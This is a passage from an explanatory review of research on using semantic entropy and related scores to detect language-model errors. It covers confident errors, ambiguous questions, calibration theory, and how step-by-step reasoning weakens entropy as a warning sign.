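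Tan and colleagues also counted errors in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If this continues, entropy will fail to detect a growing share of the remaining errors, even as the total falls. Their largest models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

### What confident errors cost a system that can decline to answer

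Entropy can be used for selective answering, in which a system answers only if its entropy is below a threshold. Confident errors limit how safe such a system can be. Suppose a model's ten samples agree completely on 400 of 1,000 questions, and 80 of those 400 answers are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 400, with an error rate of 20%. A looser threshold adds questions on which the samples disagree, but even if the model answered all 600 of them correctly, the error rate would still be 8%. A clinic that tolerates at most 5% errors therefore could not use this score at any threshold that lets the system answer.

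Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found false answers with low entropy and call this the "confidently wrong" regime. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, it had to decline nearly all of them for entropy-based scores to bring the error rate down to 15%. When they set thresholds to meet a strict target error rate on one set of questions and applied them to another, the actual error rate was well above the target.

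AUROC can be high even when many wrong answers have low entropy. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen3-4B on trivia, although many of the model's wrong answers had an entropy of zero, as did many right ones. The AUROC was high because entropy separated right answers from wrong ones over the rest of its range. The severity of the problem depends on the model, and Phillips and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short answers.

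### False claims that follow from false claims

Long answers can contain confident errors for another reason. If a model invents a university for someone, it may go on to name a department and a supervisor there. Because the invented university is now part of the text, it narrows what can plausibly come next.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long factual answers against the web and compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims directly after it. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The four models made 2,858 first claims and 10,900 later ones, so entropy was a weaker warning sign for most of the unsupported claims.

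The comparison covers only false claims. If true claims late in an answer also have lower entropy, a detector could still rank the late false claims above them. The drop in entropy alone therefore does not show how many errors the detector would miss.

The larger models in Chakrabarti's study were more accurate overall, but their accuracy declined faster over the course of an answer. At the start of a response, about 63% of the claims from Qwen3-0.6B were unsupported, compared with 11% of those from Qwen3-32B. By the end, the rates implied by Chakrabarti's estimates were about 72% and 28%. An early false claim also raised the risk of another more in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

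### Ways to catch confident errors

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the logits, the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits, so two tokens with logits of 5 and 1 get probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, as do two tokens with logits of 15 and 11. The paper suggests that larger logits indicate that the model had more training on similar material. Its method groups sampled responses by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and then averages the negative logits of the tokens in a group, so a lower "energy" means more confidence.

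When all sampled answers to a question agree, semantic entropy is zero, so it can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones and its AUROC is 0.50. On such questions, Semantic Energy, which is computed from the model's logits, had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two datasets. Over all questions, its AUROC was only 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy. Semantic Energy still relies on the model alone, and a misconception that was common in the training data could also have large logits.

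Another team, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), reported mixed results for Semantic Energy in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They scored each method on how well it chose which questions to decline, with 0 for choosing at random and 1 for first declining all the questions the model would answer wrongly. With Qwen3-14B, Semantic Energy scored 0.75 on trivia and semantic entropy scored 0.64. On AmbigQA, a dataset with many ambiguous questions, Semantic Energy did slightly worse than semantic entropy, scoring 0.39 against 0.42.

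Correctness probes add information from outside the model because they are trained on answers that someone has labelled right or wrong. Phillips and colleagues found that, among answers with zero entropy, a probe often gave higher risk scores to the wrong ones. The probe was better than semantic entropy for Qwen3-4B on trivia (0.89 against 0.84) and worse for Llama-3.2-3B (0.81 against 0.88). A simple combination of the two generally did better than either alone and allowed lower error rates in selective answering. Adding the probe didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its error targets on the hardest medical questions, where the probe was less reliable. In *HACK*, probes trained specifically on certain errors beat general methods by only 1% to 5%.

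It is not obvious what such a probe learns. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability that the model gives to the right option. They compared the predictions with this accuracy and with output consistency, which is

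1 − H / log(number of options).

Consistency is 1 if the model puts all the probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly across the options. A model that puts 0.97 on one of four options has a consistency of 0.88, whether that option is right (accuracy 0.97) or wrong (accuracy 0.01).

By the usual standard, training worked well, raising the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.04, when the researchers simply asked the untrained models, to 0.73. But when Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its predictions correlated 0.94 with consistency and only 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a random guess, even though it firmly preferred a wrong option on many questions. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84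 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were given science or medical questions, their predictions again tracked consistency.

Yax and colleagues conclude that a model learns how well it does on familiar kinds of question, and relies on how concentrated its answers are for other kinds. A correctness probe may therefore be little more than an entropy estimate on unfamiliar questions, where a warning would be most useful. This would also explain why Tan and colleagues' probes did worse on self-consistent errors when trained on a different dataset. However, Yax and colleagues studied only fairly small models that answered without reasoning.

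A second model helps detect self-consistent errors because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined it with the probe on the first model. On the science questions in the table above, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

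Some of this improvement comes from using a model that knows more. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the model itself scored 0.83, and adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 0.84–0.85. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.87, and combining the two models gave 0.88. Chakrabarti instead used a stronger model during generation, to lower the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually. This removed 35% to 74% of later false claims in six models. Anyone with enough compute to run the stronger model at every step might prefer to have it write the answer.

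Two models can share a misconception, so only outside evidence can reveal some errors. Chen and colleagues recommend splitting answers into single facts and verifying each one, as the detector described in *Enoki* does. Of these remedies, only this one can catch an error on which every available model agrees. It requires a reliable source that covers the claim, which is hardest to find for obscure or very recent facts.

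### Questions with more than one right answer

False alarms also happen on questions that a model can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, many right answers had low certainty, although the model had answered the same questions correctly every time under a plain prompt. Often, however, the cause is that the question has more than one right answer. AmbigQA includes "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" Mafic rock is the most common in oceanic crust, and granite in continental crust. A model that has learned both facts and gives each answer half the time has an entropy of 0.69, the same as a model that has learned no geology and splits its answers evenly between granite and limestone.

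More precise wording would settle the question about rocks, but some clear questions still have several answers. Tomov and colleagues contrast "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", which has one answer, insulin, with a question about which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers to the second, and asking what the user meant would not narrow them to one.

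To separate the two sources of uncertainty, they compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with a true distribution, p*:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true answers, which would remain even with complete knowledge. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which represents missing knowledge. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero if they match.

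When a question has several possible answers, we cannot calculate the second term, the divergence, from the model's probabilities alone. For any distribution p that the model gives over K answers, the divergence is zero if the true distribution equals p. If instead the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under p, that probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, and so is every score computed from them.

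Testing this requires a true distribution, which Tomov and colleagues estimated by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" they found 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for questions from AmbigQA and from *MAQA* (2024), a dataset of questions with several right answers. They then measured how often each score correctly ranked two questions by missing knowledge, which can be read like an AUROC. The ranges cover six models, except in the last row, which uses sets of three:

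| Score | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several (MAQA) | Ambiguous (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting (described below) | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, some scores ranked the models' knowledge in reverse, with higher entropy where the model's distribution was closer to the true one.

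This is strong evidence that entropy does not measure missing knowledge as Tomov and colleagues define it, but their definition is demanding. If a model answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time, its divergence from the Wikipedia counts is 0.89, which suggests a serious gap in knowledge even though both answers are right. The near-chance results therefore exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants to avoid false answers.

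When Staliūnaitė and colleagues counted any acceptable answer as right, entropy still helped predict errors on ambiguous questions, but less than on clear ones. For example, a model asked how many levels Pac-Man has can correctly answer 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. An error predictor based on semantic entropy put the chance that the model's answer was wrong at 74%. When the researchers added an estimate of the question's ambiguity, that chance fell to zero.

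Over the whole dataset, the benefit was smaller and harder to interpret. For Qwen3-14B, adding the ambiguity estimate raised semantic entropy's score on AmbigQA from 0.42 to 0.51. Using the true ambiguity labels instead raised it only to 0.47. The researchers suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The estimate may also have done better because it draws on other features of the model's responses, and so picks up signs of error as well as ambiguity. High entropy on an ambiguous question can still be a sign of a wrong answer. All five models tested were less accurate on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA and TriviaQA, even though these questions had more acceptable answers.

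### Tests that try to separate ignorance from ambiguity

If the model is uncertain because the question is ambiguous, the system should ask the user what they meant, but if the model lacks knowledge, the system should look the answer up or decline to answer. One set of probabilities cannot distinguish the two cases, so the proposed tests change the prompt and measure how the answers change.

Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). They ask a model a question, put its answer into the prompt, and ask again. The idea is that a model that has learned two right answers will keep giving both in the same proportions, whereas if a model hasn't learned the answer, its responses will shift toward the one in the prompt. The score is the mutual information between successive answers, which measures how much the first helps predict the second.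 For a model that gives each of two answers half the time, the score is zero if the second answer is independent of the first and log 2, or about 0.69, if the second always copies the first.

In Tomov and colleagues' tests, this score did no better than semantic entropy on questions with several answers, as the table above shows. They argue that its central assumption is unrealistic, because models may follow misleading text in a prompt even when they would answer correctly without it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues got even worse results with iterative prompting, which scored 0.01 on AmbigQA with Qwen3-14B, on a scale where random refusal scores 0. They also found it weak on TriviaQA (0.20), where Tomov and colleagues had found it about as good as semantic entropy, so how the method is implemented probably matters a good deal.

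*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) introduced a clarification test, which generates several more specific versions of a question and has the model answer each one. The test computes the entropy of all the answers together and subtracts the average entropy of the answers to each version. The difference is the uncertainty due to ambiguity.

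For Pac-Man, one version could ask for the total number of levels and the other for the number before the difficulty stops increasing. If the model always answers 256 to the first and 21 to the second, the overall entropy is 0.69 and the entropy within each version is zero, so the test counts all the uncertainty as ambiguity. If the model answers 256 half the time and 21 half the time to both versions, the entropy within each version is also 0.69. Subtracting this from the overall entropy leaves zero, so the test counts the uncertainty as missing knowledge.

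Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, identify two ways in which this fails:

- The model's ignorance can hide ambiguity. If it has only ever learned the number 256, it may answer 256 to both versions, and the test finds no ambiguity at all.
- Sensitivity to wording can create false ambiguity. If two versions of a clear question mean the same thing but the model answers them differently, the test treats the difference as a sign of two meanings.

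In one experiment, only the answering model changed, while the questions and clarifications stayed the same. On AmbigQA, using smaller models lowered the AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions by up to 0.04, so the test's results depend on the model as well as the question.

In their alternative, a model lists possible clarifications of the question instead of answering it, groups those with the same meaning, and estimates how likely each meaning is. The score is the entropy over these meanings. Its average AUROC over three datasets was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that uses answers. The larger gain was in efficiency, since on questions that ask for a database query the method generated about 200 tokens per question, compared with about 5,000 for the original clarification test.

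An AUROC of 0.63 is still poor, since the method ranks an ambiguous question and a clear one in the wrong order more than a third of the time. It can also flag ambiguity that makes no difference to the answer. For "What is the tallest building in the world?", height could be measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the answer may be the same building. The method does not measure missing knowledge, so a system that needs to estimate both ambiguity and missing knowledge still has to sample answers.

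Clarifying the question about diabetes medication doesn't help, because its meaning is already clear. *MAQA* found that the AUROC of existing methods fell more on questions like this than on AmbigQA's ambiguously worded questions, most of which still call for a single answer. *MAQA*'s own tests ask the model to list all the right answers at once. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, entropy and consistency between responses remained good indicators of missing knowledge in that setting, but stated confidence did not.

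This result probably differs from Tomov and colleagues' because the task is different. A model that knows three medications will name one or another when asked for one, but it can give the same list of three every time. Asking for a list removes the false alarm, but not the misses. For example, a model that always lists the same two of five medications has zero entropy over its lists, although its answer is incomplete.

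## Why should entropy track correctness at all?

Wrong answers tend to have higher semantic entropy than right ones, even though the formula for entropy doesn't include correctness. The connection must therefore come from training, and there are two theories about how. The first uses the training loss to predict when a model's confidence will match its accuracy across many questions. The second is about when a fall in entropy during a single reasoning trace means that the right answer is becoming more likely.

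### Semantic calibration

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define a model's semantic confidence on a question as the probability of its most likely answer, counting answers with the same meaning as one. To estimate it, they sample 50 responses at temperature 1, group them by meaning and take the largest group's share. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the estimated confidence is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if its most likely answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7, and likewise at every other confidence level.

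Semantic entropy uses all the grouped probabilities, while semantic confidence uses only the largest. Groups with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.61, and groups with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, though the confidence is 0.7 in both cases. Still, high confidence generally goes with low entropy, so if a model is semantically calibrated, its low-entropy answers will tend to be right.

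Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. Suppose such a model has 90% confidence on 50 questions and 50% confidence on another 50. It gets 45 of the first set right and 25 of the second. Its confidence then separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, counting ties as half, and five of its 30 errors have 90% confidence.

### Why training should remove miscalibration that is easy to correct

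Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of existing text, adjusting it to lower its loss, which is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next. A model trained only this way is called a base model.

Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7. It could lower its loss on those questions by scaling down the probability of every string in the largest group and scaling up the rest, until its confidence is 0.6. The different wordings within each group keep their relative probabilities, so only the choice of group affects the change in loss. That part of the loss falls from

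−(0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3) ≈ 0.696 to −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) ≈ 0.673.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind, at any level of confidence, would lower its loss. They also prove an approximate version for nearly calibrated models. Their proof extends *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), which showed that if an ordinary classifier is poorly calibrated, a simple correction to its outputs would noticeably reduce its loss.

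Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that training a base model makes every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is modest because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible, and related work proves something similar but weaker about families of neural networks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) relies on a similar idea but considers only one adjustment to the model, multiplying every probability above a threshold by the same factor. If the model is miscalibrated at that threshold, some factor would lower its loss, so training should already have found it.

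Developers of language models closely watch this loss, measured on new text, and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often kept training after it started rising because accuracy was still improving. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why some of those classifiers are severely overconfident.

Some adjustments are easier to learn than others. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make an answer less likely it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. Suppose it begins its answer with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's" (0.3) or "Rome" (0.2), and two-thirds of the answers beginning with "It's" go on to name Paris. The total probability of answering Paris is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Lowering this to 0.6 by the method above changes the three first-token probabilities to about 0.43, 0.30 and 0.27, and also makes Paris a little less likely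 after "It's". To compute these numbers, the model has to estimate how often "It's" leads to Paris before it has written anything.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from the original ones if such estimates are available at every point in the response. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but they don't prove that training would find it. The full argument thus remains a conjecture, with one step proved and partial support for the other two.

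The conjecture is that a base model will be semantically calibrated on a type of question if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers before it begins to respond. It does not need to predict the right answer, so researchers can check this condition without an answer key.

The questions also have to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, so where people mostly write something false, the model lowers its loss by repeating it. The theory therefore allows misconceptions in the training text to be one source of the confident falsehoods that semantic entropy misses.

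### Three predictions and their tests

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from the conjecture:

- Base models that answer directly should be semantically calibrated.
- Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses, can break calibration because it no longer minimises surprisal.
- Reasoning before answering can break calibration, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its answer until it has done the work.

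They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions. The questions came from two maths datasets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths, after a reasoning trace.

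Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This fits the theory, since a small model can be wrong about many things and still give each answer with a probability close to its chance of being correct. Answering in a sentence instead of a word also had little effect on calibration.

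Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Training on rewards may explain this. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right on 60% of them and answer B on 40%. The loss is lowest if the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. But if training gives one point for each right answer, this mixture earns only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points per question on average, while always giving A earns 0.60, so the reward favours complete confidence in A. To counter this, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a second reward designed to make agreement between sampled answers a sign that they are right.

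A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B gives more direct evidence. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises surprisal on example responses, were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimisation. That method uses pairs of better and worse responses, and many researchers would not call it reinforcement learning in the strict sense. In the abstract of their later conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues instead attribute the worse calibration to "instruction-tuning procedures".

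Other work mostly agrees that the type of training matters. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar types of data. *BaseCal* (2026) found that base models were better calibrated than their post-trained versions on free-form questions in three model families. But in Olmo2, an open model whose post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, every post-training method the study examined made calibration worse. Minimising surprisal may not be enough for good calibration if the fine-tuning examples differ from the test questions.

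Reasoning also broke calibration. On the maths problems, base models were calibrated when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, although many individual attempts disagreed with it. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right and the wrong answers are scattered, the most common of 50 answers will nearly always be right, while the semantic confidence is only about 0.6. An underconfident model can still give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, so this result alone doesn't show that reasoning makes entropy a poor warning of errors. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder set.

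### Can a model predict its own answers?

The three predictions are indirect tests of the theory, and earlier researchers had made versions of them for other reasons. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained the weights to give final answers immediately, in the same proportions as the model's own samples. For the models that reasoned, this meant skipping the reasoning. The model was well calibrated when the trained weights closely matched its answer distribution, and not otherwise.

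This supports the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and response style, all on grade-school maths. The match and calibration were both poor in all the cases with reasoning, and otherwise only when the smallest model answered in sentences. Another difference between reasoning and direct answers could therefore produce much the same pattern.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, looked for a signal that is already present before reasoning starts. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems and measured how concentrated each one's probabilities were for the first token of its response. They then checked how well this predicted whether the model's most common answer would be right:

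| Version | Average AUROC over four maths datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 0.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces | 0.53 |
| Distillation (a stronger model's probabilities as the target) | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 |

None of the versions gave a strong signal. After reinforcement learning, the model was more confident about its first token on problems it went on to fail. Two of the datasets have only 30 problems each, but the AUROC was also far below chance (0.26) on the largest, which has 500. First-token confidence, the most accessible signal, is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will succeed. The model's hidden states might still predict success better, because a first token such as "To" or "Let" depends more on style than on the answer.

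Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared base models' entropy per token in their own text with their surprisal on human text. The two should match, but the entropy was too high, and the gap widened as the text got longer, probably because small early errors lead the model into unfamiliar contexts. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues prove that the entropy can be corrected without raising the loss if some method can predict the future entropy of any unfinished text. The theory of semantic calibration faces a similar obstacle, since correction there also depends on predicting what the model will go on to write.

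### When lower entropy means progress

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues study what happens within a trace. At any point in its reasoning, a model has an implicit distribution over final answers, which we can estimate by letting it continue many times from that point. They define two quantities for each new piece of the trace:

entropy reduction = answer entropy before − answer entropy after

true-answer gain = log p(right answer) after − log p(right answer) before

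Entropy reduction can be measured without an answer key, but measuring the change in the right answer's log-probability requires one. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first is right. After another line of reasoning, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05. Entropy has fallen from 1.09 to 0.52, a reduction of 0.57 nats. The right answer's probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, which changes its log-probability by log(0.1/0.4) ≈ −1.39. Someone who saw only the entropy would think the reasoning was going well.

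The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption is that this doesn't happen on average:

E[true-answer gain | entropy reduction > 0] > 0.

The assumption is that when a piece of reasoning lowers the answer entropy, it also raises the log-probability of the right answer on average. If this holds, researchers are justified in treating falling entropy as progress, although individual steps can still lower entropy while making the right answer less likely.

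Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that the assumption can fail even if entropy falls at every opportunity. In their counterexample, a model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of two answers. Its first token takes it with equal probability to a point where the right answer has 0.9 or a point where it has 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 either way, but the average gain is

½ log(0.9/0.5) + ½ log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −0.51.

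The problem is more general than this example. A model's probability for an answer before a step is the average of its probabilities after each possible step, weighted by how likely the model is to take that step. The average probability of the right answer therefore can't rise over the model's own traces. The average log-probability can't rise either, because a fall in probability changes the logarithm more than an equal rise does. For these traces, the assumption can hold only if the steps that don't lower entropy reduce the log-probability of the right answer on average.

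Studying only successful traces hides this. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure the chance that a model will finish with the right answer if it continues from a given point. They prove that, on average, this chance never falls along traces that end correctly. In the counterexample, it rises because only the successes are selected. Of the traces that end correctly, 90% passed through the good first token, so their average chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Individual successful traces were often uneven. On problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, they classed only 42% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-7B as steadily improving, and 36% of those from Qwen3-32B.

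Evidence also suggests that reasoning can make a model more certain without good reason. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's initial belief predicts which way further reasoning will move it. An ideal reasoner's initial belief would not predict this, because anyone who expects to become more certain should be more certain already. In models including GPT-4o and Llama 4, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

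### What training adds

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that human explanations tend to narrow down the answer as they proceed, partly because limited memory leads people to express information piece by piece. They prove that if a model matches the distribution of its training text closely enough, it will inherit a version of this pattern, in which its traces carry information about its own final answer, though that answer may be wrong. Ordinary text contains many arguments that lead to false conclusions, but supervised fine-tuning on questions with worked solutions and correct answers can link the model's traces to what is true.

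The alignment coefficient measures the connection between entropy and correctness. One trace is sampled for each question and stopped at regular intervals. At each stop, the model generates 16 continuations, which give estimates of the answer entropy and the right answer's surprisal. The coefficient is the correlation between these two estimates along the trace. It is positive if the right answer becomes more likely as entropy falls, and negative if it becomes less likely.

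They tested sixteen models on grade-school maths (GSM8K), short arithmetic stories (SVAMP), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and competition maths (MATH). These are some of the average coefficients on the three easier datasets:

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base | −0.53 | 0.17 | −0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | −0.36 | 0.42 | −0.37 |
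| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled, a reasoning model | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Post-training usually strengthened alignment, but there were clear exceptions. The base Qwen2.5 models were strongly aligned on the easier datasets, perhaps because their training text contained more worked reasoning. DeepSeek-Chat was less well aligned than base Qwen2.5-3B, despite its instruction tuning. The R1-distilled model did well on the other datasets but had a coefficient of −0.77 on MATH.

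Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues think results like this show that alignment weakens when problems exceed a model's ability. Their set-up could also explain them. They limited each output to 600 tokens, although reasoning models often write thousands on a hard problem, and they counted outputs without a readable answer as "null". If all 16 continuations run out of space, they all count as "null" and the entropy is zero. If four of the 16 continuations from a later stop reach the right answer and the rest still run out of space, the entropy rises to 0.56 while the right answer becomes more likely. The coefficient would then be negative because the model was making progress.

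A training experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions from GSM8K and measured alignment during training on separate questions from the same dataset. The coefficient started negative, rose steadily and stayed positive. Scrambling the order of the tokens in a trace removed the alignment in four models, so trace length alone does not explain it. However, scrambled text is so unlike normal text that any model might fail on it.

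None of these experiments tests the assumption directly, as the paper states. The assumption is about the average gain over the steps where entropy falls, while the coefficient is a correlation over a whole trace. The coefficient also depends heavily on accuracy. If there are only two possible answers and the more probable one is gaining, entropy falls. The right answer's surprisal falls too if the right answer is the one gaining, and rises otherwise. If every trace had a coefficient of either 1 or −1, an average of 0.7 would mean that 85% of traces were heading to the right answer. Fine-tuning Gemma on maths solutions presumably made it better at maths, which would raise the coefficient even if wrong traces ended just as confidently as before.

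### Why base models look good in one theory and bad in the other

Both teams tested the base version of Gemma-2-2B. Nakkiran and colleagues report that nearly all base models are well calibrated when they answer directly, while Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B has an alignment coefficient of −0.53 on grade-school maths. These results are compatible because calibration compares confidence with accuracy across many questions, while alignment follows the probabilities within one trace.

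A model can be perfectly calibrated before it reasons and then lose entropy without becoming more accurate. Suppose it gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on each of 100 questions, and each answer is right as often as its probability implies. Its top answer is then right on 40 questions, which matches its confidence of 0.4. Now suppose it writes a trace for each question that adds no information and ends by settling on one of the three answers with those same probabilities. Entropy falls from 1.09 nats to zero on every question, but the trace ends at the right answer on only about 34 of them (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34). On the other 66 or so, the probability of the right answer also falls to zero.

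If we sample many traces per question, the three answers still appear in their original proportions, and the model is as well calibrated as before. The low entropy at the end of each trace shows only that the model has settled on an answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction for confidence scores in general, separately measuring how well a score distinguishes right from wrong responses to the same question.

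The theories also seem to conflict on post-training, which tends to damage calibration and strengthen alignment. Suppose tuning raises a model's confidence to 95% and its accuracy to 80%. The model is overconfident, but most of its traces move towards the right answer, so its average alignment is probably positive. Its entropy will be low on nearly all questions, including most of the 20% it gets wrong.

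### A reasoning model on a problem it cannot solve

A model that met the condition for semantic calibration would have low confidence on the kinds of problem it usually fails, and its answers would vary between attempts. A reasoning model doesn't meet the condition, because reinforcement learning has moved it away from minimising surprisal and it can't predict its answer before it reasons, so the theory makes no prediction either way. In the experiments, instruction-tuned models that reasoned were overconfident on the harder maths problems, which suggests that their answers agree more often than they should.

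The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption holds only if training has linked traces on similar problems to right answers. Reinforcement learning can't create that link on problems where the model never finds a right answer to reward. The model will probably still narrow down its options as it writes a trace, because it has learned that traces end in answers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore expect entropy to fall along the trace even when the model is converging on a wrong answer. Repeated sampling would reveal the failure only if the traces ended in different answers.

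## What does switching on step-by-step reasoning do to entropy as a warning sign?

Step-by-step reasoning usually makes a language model more accurate. It also lowers the entropy of the model's answers, including the wrong ones, so the remaining errors are harder to detect. Token entropy at the final answer becomes an unreliable warning sign. Entropy across repeated answers to the same question stays useful, although the model repeats the same wrong answer more often after long reasoning.

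### Detectors under chain-of-thought prompting

A chain-of-thought prompt tells a model to work through a question in steps before it answers. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested how this affects error detection. They began with multiple-choice questions, where a model's probabilities for the options give an entropy directly. These are some of the results without and then with the prompt, with AUROCs for those probabilities:

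| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Change in entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Science (ARC) | 90.5% → 97.7% | −72% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Common sense | 90.2% → 95.0% | −49% | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Academic subjects (MMLU) | 80.8% → 91.6% | −54% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | Science (ARC) | 67.4% → 87.9% | −93% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
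| R1-distilled Llama-8B | Common sense | 59.3% → 72.4% | −93% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | Academic subjects (MMLU) | 54.6% → 77.4% | −87% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

With the prompt, the R1-distilled reasoning model had lower entropy than Llama on all three datasets, although it made more mistakes.

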